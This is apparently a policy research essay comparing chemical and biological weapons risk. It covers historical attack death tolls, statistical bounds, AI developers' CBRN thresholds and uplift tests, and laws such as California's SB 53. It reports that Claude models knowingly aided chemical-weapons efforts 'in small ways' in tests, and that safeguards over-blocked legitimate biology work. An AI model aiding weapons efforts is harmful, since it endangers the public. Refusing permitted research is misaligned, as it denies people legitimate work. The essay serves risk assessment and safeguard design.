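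The case against Sudan's army is at an earlier stage. The United States accuses it of using chemical weapons in the civil war that began in 2023, and Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) reported further allegations in September. Former investigators quoted in Harding's *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* (2026) said there was a very strong circumstantial case that chemical weapons were used in a 2024 attack at the al-Jaili oil refinery. Sudan's government said in July that it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

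The OPCW was still examining the allegations in late November. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) describes as a setback Sudan's loss of its seat on the organisation's Executive Council, which takes effect in May 2027. But Rwanda lost its seat in the same vote, so Sudan's loss is weak evidence of what other governments believe. Nobody has yet verified a death toll for the alleged attacks.

### Attacks by private groups

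Most attacks by private groups kill nobody. The best figures come from a University of Maryland database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots since 1990. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, counts 284 attacks and attempted attacks up to 2024, of which 83.5 per cent involved chemicals. The agent is known to have killed people in 65 of the 284, and there is too little information to tell in another 28. Even if all 28 killed someone, 67 per cent of the attacks caused no deaths from the agent, so the median death toll is zero, while the mean is about two.

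The university also runs the Global Terrorism Database, which covers all types of terrorism since 1970. In *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025) found 353 chemical incidents in the database. The most common death toll was zero for every type of chemical. The highest was 200, in an incident where the chemical could not be classified.

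Total deaths depend heavily on what each study includes:

| Study | Years | Events | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | 1990–2024 | 284 attacks and attempts of all four kinds | 546 | At least 5,845 |
| Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) | 1990–2020 | 434 chemical events, including plots | 965 | 7,540 |
| Tin, Pepper and colleagues (2021) | 1970–2018 | 347 chemical attacks | 921 | 13,361 |
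| Castro-Delgado and colleagues | 1970–2021 | 353 chemical incidents | 44 | 996 |

The last row cannot be right, because the total cannot be 44 deaths if one incident killed 200 people. The first two rows use versions of the same database, yet the row covering more years has fewer deaths. Binder counts only people killed by the chemical or other agent, while Tin, Cheng and colleagues report total fatalities, which probably include people killed by explosives in the same attacks.

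Biological attacks have killed far fewer people than chemical attacks. Tin, Cheng and colleagues count 123 biological events with 19 deaths. The 1991 and 1993 estimates had the opposite ranking, with anthrax far above nerve agents. These findings are compatible because the estimates assumed a working weapon, and most groups in the database did not have one.

Purely criminal attacks are in separate databases. Binder reports that 12 lone criminals killed at least five people each, 203 in all, and that only one was known to have an advanced education. Somebody with little training can therefore kill five or more people with poison, but these cases average 17 deaths and are weak evidence about whether such a person could kill thousands.

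### Whether the highest toll so far is a limit

The history of terrorism shows that past death tolls don't limit how deadly a later attack can be. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analyses 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people by the paper's count, and the next deadliest, in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. A maximum based on the other 13,273 attacks would have been too low by a factor of more than five.

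Clauset and Woodard then removed the New York attack from the data and estimated the probability of an attack that large over the whole period. Their estimates ranged from 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the statistical model. The attack was therefore not extremely unlikely, even though no attack in the remaining data came close to it in size.

Past attacks can still limit how likely a worse one is. Suppose that every attack has the same chance *p* of killing more than some number of people, and that the attacks are independent. The chance that none of *n* attacks passes that number is:

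(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, the chance of a clean record is about 5 per cent. A higher *p* would make that chance lower, so 1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper limit. In general the limit is about 3/*n*, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

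None of the 353 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database study killed more than 200 people. If the incidents were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of an attack killing that many would be about 0.85 per cent.

This is only limited reassurance. If the true chance were 1 per cent, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the next 300 attacks killed more than 200 people. And if past and future attacks are alike, the deadliest of 600 is as likely to be in the second 300 as in the first, so a record set over 300 attacks has about an even chance of being broken in the next 300.

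How soon that might happen depends on how often attacks occur. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that chemical incidents fell from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. At five attacks a year, it would take 60 years to reach 300, and a 1 per cent chance per attack would mean about a 5 per cent chance per year.

### Why 300 attacks are not 300 tests

The attacks in these databases are far from independent. Binder links the main peaks in the data to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. In 1998 China reported 22 events by a single group. If a group does not know how to carry out a very deadly attack, each repeated failure adds little new evidence.

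Suppose that 300 attacks came from 30 groups, and that each group's ability determined whether it could pass a given toll. There would then be only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit on the chance that a new group could pass that toll would be about 10 per cent. Counting each attack as a separate test gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent for a single attack.

The rule also assumes that future attackers will be like past ones. Binder writes that private groups generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, but also that insurgents' use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. Mohtadi and Murshid (2009) point out in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism* that terrorists, unlike natural disasters, adapt by changing tactics and weapons. The limited harm done by unskilled groups is therefore weak evidence about how much harm a skilled group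 could do.

### Fitting a curve to the death tolls

Some researchers have tried to estimate the chance of attacks worse than any on record by fitting a curve to the ones that have happened. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, used a power law:

*P*(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−*α*)

Here *x* is the number of people killed or injured, *P*(*x*) is how often attacks of that size occur, and *α* determines how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. A smaller *α* means very large attacks are less rare compared with small ones, which statisticians call a heavier tail.

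The value of *α* was about 2.5 for explosives and about 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons, the lowest of any weapon type. On these fits, attacks with ten times the casualties are about 33 times rarer for explosives, but only about three times rarer for chemical and biological weapons. A chemical or biological attack that breaks the record would typically cause about four times as many casualties as the previous record.

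The chemical and biological estimate uses only 19 attacks, and Tokyo accounts for about 96 per cent of their casualties. The other 18 killed or injured about 11 people each on average. Clauset and colleagues warn that the data are sparse and that their Tokyo figure of 5,012 is too high. Most of those 5,012 people had mild symptoms at worst, so a curve fitted to deaths would look very different.

Mohtadi and Murshid collected 450 chemical, biological and radiological incidents from 1950 to 2005. They found that deaths varied too little to model, so they also used casualties. They put the chance of a day with at least 1,000 casualties from these weapons at 0.28, and of one with at least 10,000 at 0.08. For conventional weapons the figures were 0.56 and 0.03, so the unconventional weapons were less likely to reach 1,000 casualties in a day but more likely to reach 10,000. In a companion paper,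 *Risk Analysis of Chemical, Biological, or Radionuclear Threats*, they put the chance of an event with 5,000 casualties at 0.1 to 0.3.

These estimates look too high. If the 0.28 is an annual chance, like the other forecasts in the 2009 paper, about 15 such days should occur in 52 years. The study by Castro-Delgado and colleagues covers 52 years, and only its nerve agent and tear gas categories include any attack that injured 1,000 people. Mohtadi and Murshid call their own analysis crude.

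Their work on terrorism in general also shows why a fitted curve cannot settle whether death tolls have a maximum. They took the deadliest day in each half-year and fitted a curve that could either end at a maximum or continue without limit. The data favoured a curve without limit when they used the raw death tolls, but one with a maximum when they used the logarithms of the same tolls.

Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that discussants of Clauset and Woodard's paper disputed how to model rare events and questioned the assumption that terrorist attacks are independent and follow the same distribution. The fitted models are useful evidence that a much worse attack would not be surprising, but not of how likely one is.

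### Physical limits and past frequency

There are two separate reasons to expect limited deaths from a chemical attack. One is the physical limit on how many people a release can kill, however skilled the attacker. This limit does not depend on the historical record, but it rises with the amount of agent released, and we cannot work out from physics how much an attacker will have.

The other reason is that private groups have rarely killed many people with chemicals. The databases are good evidence that most attempts kill nobody and that groups like those of the past seldom kill more than a few dozen people, but they don't rule out a worse attack.

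Combining the two gives a better estimate than either alone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that when an event has never happened, analysts should use everything else they know about it, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For chemical attacks, that includes physical limits. A power law with an *α* of 1.5 has an infinite average, which is impossible with a finite amount of poison and a finite population, so the distribution must have an upper limit.

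Private groups have caused far less harm than is physically possible. Their highest recorded toll is 200, while an industrial quantity of gas can kill thousands, as it did at Bhopal. Most of that gap exists because the groups lacked things such as materials, expertise and time. If a future group had more of these, the physical limit on the harm from a given amount of agent would still hold, but past low tolls would no longer be a good guide to the harm the group could cause.

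## How AI developers and laws treat chemical weapons

The written rules of AI developers and legislators usually put chemical and biological weapons in one category, but developers have focused their testing on biology. The rules also differ on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Some set the minimum at about 50 people killed or seriously injured, and one sets it at an event as bad as COVID-19. The deadliest chemical attacks on record fall between these two thresholds, but most recorded attacks fall below the lower one.

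### What the companies' thresholds cover

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets the lower one, which covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" and then use them.

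The higher threshold, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, is for novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could do the work. A footnote in the policy specifies weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Chemical weapons would hardly qualify under that footnote. Governments have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths, while the usual estimate for all gas deaths in the First World War is about 90,000. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and no recorded chemical attack has caused harm on that scale. Anthropic presumably has smaller disasters in mind for the lower threshold, since it would otherwise have little reason to mention chemical weapons there.

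OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also groups chemical weapons with biological ones. A model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer, to create known biological or chemical threats. It has "Critical" capability if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. The framework's example of a new threat is also biological. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

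Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 covers all four types of CBRN weapon with one threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold itself doesn't specify a number of victims.

Researchers sometimes leave chemical weapons out of these combined categories. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn the companies' thresholds into common standards. They describe the main companies as tracking cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, and don't analyse chemical weapons separately.

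Their method could still apply to chemical weapons. It estimates the harm from each type of attack as:

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

Expected annual harm is *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. The risk from AI is the difference between this figure with and without AI. Unlike a rule based only on the worst case, a rule based on expected harm would account for chemical attacks being more common than biological ones. But Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical limit even for biological weapons, although companies have tested their models far more for biological risks than for chemical ones.

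### What the companies test

Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows that the company gave priority to biology, the only CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) field in which it ran its own tests. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) Anthropic said it did "not currently run specific evaluations on chemical risks internally". It relied on chemical risk analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, and applied some safeguards against chemical misuse. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US Department of Energy.

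In one of those tests, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with ordinary internet access scored an average of 25 per cent, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had judged that a score up to 2.8 times as high would keep the risk acceptable and that one at least five times as high would add significant risk. The result was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out dangerous uplift and released the model with stronger safeguards.

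Anthropic was highly cautious in applying the safeguards without confirming the danger. Both the safeguards and the evidence for them mainly concerned biological misuse. Nobody ran a matching trial for chemical weapons, so the result does not directly measure how much Claude Opus 4 could have helped with one.

By 2026 Anthropic was testing for chemical risks itself, though much less thoroughly than for biological ones. For the September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 3 means the help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts put the model at about the level of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median score was 2.

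The median chemistry score was therefore higher than the median biology score. Three people are far too few to show that the model was more dangerous in chemistry, especially when one of them found it no better than a textbook or a simple web search. But the ratings don't justify assuming that chemical uplift is smaller, and they vary so widely that it would be worth asking more chemists.

All five automated tests on that card were biological, as was an exercise in which biologists worked with AI specialists to protect crops against an engineered disease. The reviewers also found that the model made serious numerical errors and gave overly optimistic plans. Users with enough expertise to challenge the model often caught these mistakes, while others continued working from them. Expert ratings may therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice.

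Anthropic has treated its recent models as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones. In June 2026, it called this a "much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same decision in September.

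It did so again for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Neither exercise tested help with a chemical weapon. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have changed it.

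MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises Anthropic's dependence on tests that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test its reviewers could find for the novel-weapons threshold dated from May 2026 and covered the design of RNA, a biological molecule. Anthropic depends on expert labour even more in chemistry, because the September card reports no automated chemical tests.

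OpenAI's decisions have also rested mainly on biology. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as its first system with High capability in the combined biological and chemical category. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. As with Claude Opus 4, a biological concern triggered safeguards for the whole category.

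Google's tests for Gemini 2.5, also in 2025, included the chemistry section of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. WMDP has 408 chemistry questions and 1,273 biology questions. It measures knowledge relevant to weapons, which is a weak guide to how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

The companies' reports are also hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that checked model reports against a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests and found that none fully met it.

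### Amazon's uplift trial

The Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues is the most useful public comparison of chemical and biological uplift, because it tested both in the same way. Participants in the chemical part had taken at least one college chemistry course but had not finished a chemistry degree. Of these, 47 used only a search engine, 45 used a search engine and then revised their plans with the model, and 45 used the model from the start. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or crime graded each plan.

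To confirm material uplift, the researchers required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 per cent of the scoring range on the same measure, both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

| Weapon | Model help rated expert-level | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material uplift confirmed |
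|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | Not assessed | No |

The third column gives the experts' average estimate for plans made with the model's help. It doesn't measure how much the model improved those plans, since some might have been just as good without it.

When people used the model to revise chemical plans, it improved the practical side, such as avoiding the police. This improvement was almost as large as required, but the experts found no improvement in the science. The estimated chance of mass casualties from the chemical plans was also above a benchmark that the researchers had based on how often real attempts succeeded, while the estimate for the biological plans was below its own benchmark.

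The trial therefore found more cause for concern in chemistry than in biology, although developers have usually tested biology first. This is a reason to run more chemical trials, but not strong evidence that AI helps more with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Each scenario used only one agent and target, so a different choice could have changed the ranking.

The trial didn't confirm uplift, but with about 45 people in a group and such a demanding rule, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. We can also learn little from it about people with more training, because the researchers deliberately excluded them. On the other hand, a plan that looks good to an expert may still fail in practice.

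After the trial, Amazon trained the model to resist the kinds of requests that had caused concern and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded any of the thresholds when they tested it again.

### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body whose chemical analysis Anthropic relied on, has tested models in chemistry since at least 2024. In May of that year, it reported on five models that had answered more than 600 expert-written questions in chemistry and biology. Several did about as well as people with PhD-level training.

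The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and exceeded it by up to 60 per cent by December 2025.

These results weaken any claim that models are too poor at chemistry to matter. But the institute combined both subjects in its main scores, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement was in chemistry. Its best-known result on help for novices was about recovering a virus. Also, a model that answers questions better than a chemist may still not enable a novice to do a chemist's work.

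The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works with developers before they release models. Governments may know more than they publish, since detailed test results could help an attacker. This secrecy is reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether government testing has made up for the companies' limited chemical tests.

### Safeguards for chemical requests

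For models at its lower threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones as they happen. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, restricts who can get exemptions, and protects the models' weights from theft. According to the September card, these protections are for the combined chemical and biological category.

The extra safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, are mostly for biology. The two are the same underlying model with different protections. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos as available only to organisations that pass a verification process. It doesn't mention chemistry safeguards separately.

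Some chemical questions nevertheless fall under the biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Fable passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Toxicology is the study of poisons, and chemists use molecular design as much as biologists do, so the safeguards may cover more chemistry than their name suggests. They also restricted legitimate users, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

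Anthropic's safeguard testing has followed the same pattern as its model testing. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of matching outside testers at finding ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers. In October the company declared the goal complete after comparing its automated system with outsiders' attempts on the biological weapons classifiers. That success probably carries over to the chemical weapons classifiers to some extent, but it is only indirect evidence about them.

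The safeguards have also had gaps. Anthropic's classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Far fewer people could have exploited the gap than if it had affected the general public.

Training a model to refuse can also fail. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when operating a computer in certain tests, had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" (Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026)). Such support is not necessarily uplift, but the finding shows why developers add classifiers that work independently of the model. In a separate risk report that month, Anthropic ranked chemical risk below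 biological risk but still assessed the two together.

### How the laws define catastrophic harm

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of the following in a single incident:

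- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets the same casualty threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it offers no legal basis for treating a chemical attack with 60 deaths as less than catastrophic. But it doesn't specify which tests developers must run, so a company could publish a framework that covers both kinds of weapon and still test mostly for biological risks.

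The law also makes an exception for information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This could matter more for chemistry than for most subjects, because libraries already hold so much information about dangerous chemistry. The exception should not cover a model that turns scattered facts into expert guidance, although lawyers could disagree about which outputs count as such guidance.

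The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher minimum, defining critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The state later amended the act to follow California more closely, and Anterola and colleagues put the minimum for both laws at more than 50 people.

The European Union sets no minimum number of victims for a risk to count as systemic. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act's code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers must assess. These include the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the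 barriers for malicious people or significantly increasing the harm they could do.

The EU definition is the hardest to apply to past attacks because it depends on how much a model changes an attacker's abilities, not on a fixed death toll. A model that made small chlorine attacks much easier might meet the code's definition, even if each attack harmed fewer than 50 people.

Anthropic says that its use of "catastrophic risk" does not follow any legal definition, and that it addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. It may therefore have to assess a chemical attack under SB 53 even if the attack would be too small for its voluntary policy to cover.

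### Past attacks against the thresholds

None of the historical attacks involved an AI model, so none would meet the full legal definitions. The table compares only the size of each attack with the numbers in the rules, using the best-supported death tolls and counting "thousands" as at least 2,000 people.

| Attack | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | Thousands dead or gravely injured |
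|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Only if most of the 58 people admitted to hospital count | No | No |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Yes, narrowly | Only if moderate cases count | No |
| Douma, 2018 | Yes, with 8 serious injuries | Yes, with 57 serious injuries | No |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Yes, on deaths alone | Yes, with 11 serious injuries | No |
| Sardasht, 1987 | Yes, on deaths alone | Yes, on deaths alone | Only if a large share of those treated count |
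| Ghouta, 2013 | Yes, on deaths alone | Yes, on deaths alone | Only if many of the injured count |
| Ypres and Bolimów, 1915 (each) | Yes, on deaths alone | Yes, on deaths alone | Only if many of the injured count |
| Halabja, 1988 | Yes, on deaths alone | Yes, on deaths alone | Yes, on deaths alone |

In the Tokyo attack, doctors classed 54 patients as severe or critical, just above California's threshold of 50. If only these patients count as seriously injured, the attack meets California's test but not New York's original 100-person test. If the 984 moderate cases also count, it easily meets both. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so the result for an attack like Tokyo's would depend on a judgment that doctors made inconsistently.

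The Amazon trial's minimum of 100 casualties is easier to reach than either legal threshold because it counts casualties of any severity. The Matsumoto attack killed only eight people but caused about 600 casualties, so a developer that excluded scenarios below 100 casualties would still include it. The same attack may not have been large enough to meet SB 53's threshold.

Most attacks by private groups would meet none of the tests based on deaths and serious injuries. The agent killed nobody in at least two-thirds of the attacks in Binder's data, and the highest toll for a chemical incident in the Global Terrorism Database is 200. The legal minimum of 50 therefore excludes ordinary poisonings but includes the few attacks by private groups that did much more harm than usual.

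SB 53's single-incident rule matters a great deal for campaigns of repeated attacks. The chlorine attacks in Syria averaged less than one death and about 22 injuries each. Very few would meet the 50-person threshold individually, but their combined casualties would exceed it many times over. If an AI model had helped with all of them, a court might have to decide whether that help made them one incident.

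OpenAI's minimum of thousands of people killed or gravely injured excludes both of Aum's attacks. Halabja is the only single attack that clearly meets it on deaths alone, though the accident at Bhopal would also be large enough. Whether attacks such as Ypres and Ghouta meet it depends on how many survivors were gravely injured, which nobody counted reliably. The minimum covers only chemical events on a scale that has so far required a state's air force or an industrial quantity of poison.

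Every chemical attack on record killed far fewer people than COVID-19. Killing 7 million people would take 1,400 attacks with 5,000 deaths each, the top of the usual range for Halabja. Even the highest estimate for Bhopal, about 25,000 deaths, is less than half of 1 per cent of that number. Anthrax might not meet a threshold set at the scale of COVID-19 either, since the Office of Technology Assessment's worst estimate was 3 million deaths. Such a threshold therefore applies mainly to contagious agents, even if the policy that contains it also names chemical weapons.

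## Does bounded harm justify less precaution?

Anthropic has come closest to using the bounded-harm argument as company policy. In its February 2026 risk report, it prioritized biological agents that could cause a pandemic over chemical weapons, which it thought less likely to enable a catastrophe of similar size attributable to AI. Attackers using chemicals would probably need many smaller attacks for the total harm to be catastrophic, and Anthropic expected this to create chances to detect them before that point.

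The basic argument has a gap, because dilution does not limit the number of releases. Anthropic fills it by arguing that every attack also gives the police another chance to find the group. A contagious agent might need only one successful release, and arresting the attacker afterwards would not stop the disease. If a developer can't guard equally well against every weapon, it makes sense to guard most strictly against the kind that is hardest to stop once used.

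### Whether repeated attacks lead to detection

The casualty record partly supports this reasoning for small groups. Police began raiding Aum's buildings within 48 hours of the Tokyo attack, but they had left the sect free for nine months after Matsumoto. In Syria, the government kept using gas for years, and monitors recorded hundreds of attacks. The Syrian case matters less because Anthropic was considering people with modest resources, who are more likely to need an AI model's help.

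Detection also requires governments to employ people who know what to look for. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) write in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that the United States has ended annual reports, closed an advisory committee and cut trained staff in the field of unconventional weapons. The bodies they describe mostly advised on policy and did not investigate crimes, so it is unclear how much their loss affects detection.

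In the same report, Anthropic said that chemical and biological attacks are both worrying partly because they may come without early warning signs. The two claims are compatible, since an attack that comes without warning can still alert the police to the next one, though too late to help the first victims. Detection after the first attack prevents a catastrophe only if "catastrophe" means far more casualties than one attack can cause. Under California's SB 53, a single attack that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people could be large enough to count.

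Anthropic kept its focus on pandemics in its next risk report, in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with this priority, calling a chemical attack, or a biological attack that does not sustain itself, "terrible but a much smaller threat".

The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the chemical and biological risk its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it originally published. The February assessment had overlooked contractors whose conversations ran without classifiers. Anthropic later used another model to search those conversations for harmful biological content. After it excluded its own teams' work and deliberate safety tests, 62 flagged conversations remained. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is much less reassuring about chemistry, because a search for biological content could easily miss a conversation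 about a chemical weapon.

### Harm that spreads

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that contagion matters so much to the company because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, making it "qualitatively different from weapons with more local effects".

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues develop a general principle of this kind. They reserve strict precaution for harm that can spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. Under strict precaution, people who want to take a risk must first show that it is safe. For harm that stays local, Taleb and colleagues think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough.

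Their reason is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If the chance of ruin is *p* each year, the chance of at least one ruinous event in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the annual probability *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. A society can recover from a local disaster and weigh its losses against the benefits of the activity that caused it, but it can do neither after a disaster it does not survive.

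By this test, a chemical attack calls for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The gas attack on Halabja devastated the town but did not spread to other cities. A pandemic clearly meets the first half of the test because it spreads, but whether it meets the second half depends on what counts as ruin. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible, even a newly designed one. Taleb and colleagues also applied their principle to genetically modified crops, which many scientific bodies consider no riskier than conventional ones. The principle is therefore a good reason to treat contagious agents more strictly, but people can disagree about which harms belong in the strictest category.

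Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied the death tolls of 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years. The largest were so much deadlier than the rest that one new pandemic could greatly raise the average, which makes the average of past tolls a poor guide to what to expect. Sources cited in Anthropic's February report estimate that the 1918 influenza killed 2 per cent of the world's population and the Black Death 30 per cent of Europe's. Two per cent of today's population would be about 160 million people.

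Old death tolls are rough estimates, and most of these epidemics predate modern medicine. A few enormous events also dominate the record of chemical and biological terrorism, so a heavy tail alone does not distinguish the two kinds of weapon. The more important difference is that the amount of agent limits the toll of a chemical release, so its tail ends at a much lower number.

### A worked example

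A smaller disaster can matter more than a larger one if it is much more likely. The example below uses invented numbers and the method of Anterola and colleagues, which multiplies the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success. For simplicity, it assumes that AI increases the number of attempts but does not change their chance of success.

| | Chemical attack | Pandemic |
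|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per year because of AI | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 1% |
| Extra successes per year | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Expected extra deaths per year | 10 | 100 |

Suppose AI adds one successful chemical attack per century and one pandemic per 100,000 years, and the pandemic kills ten thousand times as many people. The chemical attack is a thousand times as likely, but the expected harm from the pandemic is still ten times as high.

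This supports taking less precaution against chemical weapons, but some is still justified because ten expected deaths a year is a serious harm. A society that would spend $10 million to prevent one death should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year to prevent these ten, and up to $1 billion to prevent the hundred expected pandemic deaths.

The ranking also depends on the inputs. The two expected harms would be equal if AI added one successful chemical attack every ten years instead of every hundred, or if each chemical attack killed 10,000 people. But if the pandemic killed 160 million people, its expected harm would be 1,600 deaths a year, or 160 times the chemical figure.

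Anthropic's August estimates suggest how uncertain the real pandemic figures are. According to Mowshowitz, the company put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19 at 1 to 10 per cent. It gave each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade of being used. Its overall estimates range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three chances gives this range if there are about ten such groups.

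At 10 million deaths per event, that range would mean between 50 and 20,000 expected deaths a year. The invented example is near the bottom of the range. But Anthropic's estimates cover the total risk from well-funded programmes, not the extra risk that AI creates by helping small groups. Mowshowitz thinks several of the probabilities are too low, especially the chance that someone releases a finished weapon by accident. There is no comparable estimate for chemical weapons, so the expected harms can't yet be compared precisely.

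Arnold and Mauroni are sceptical of planning around such scenarios at all. They complain that hypothetical AI-enabled biological weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin in Ukraine. They want policymakers to give more weight to current trends than to the possible effects of new technology.

This is a good reason for governments to prepare for the chemical attacks already happening, but a weaker one for AI developers to tighten their chemical safeguards. The developers' decision depends on the harm their models would add, and Russia had chemical weapons long before language models existed. Arnold and Mauroni's scepticism also applies to AI-enabled chemical terrorism, which is largely hypothetical.

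### If AI leads to many more attacks

A chemical weapons expert can advise only a few people, but many people can use an AI model at once. A model without safeguards could therefore help many small groups, and a limit on deaths per attack would not limit the total deaths from all their attacks.

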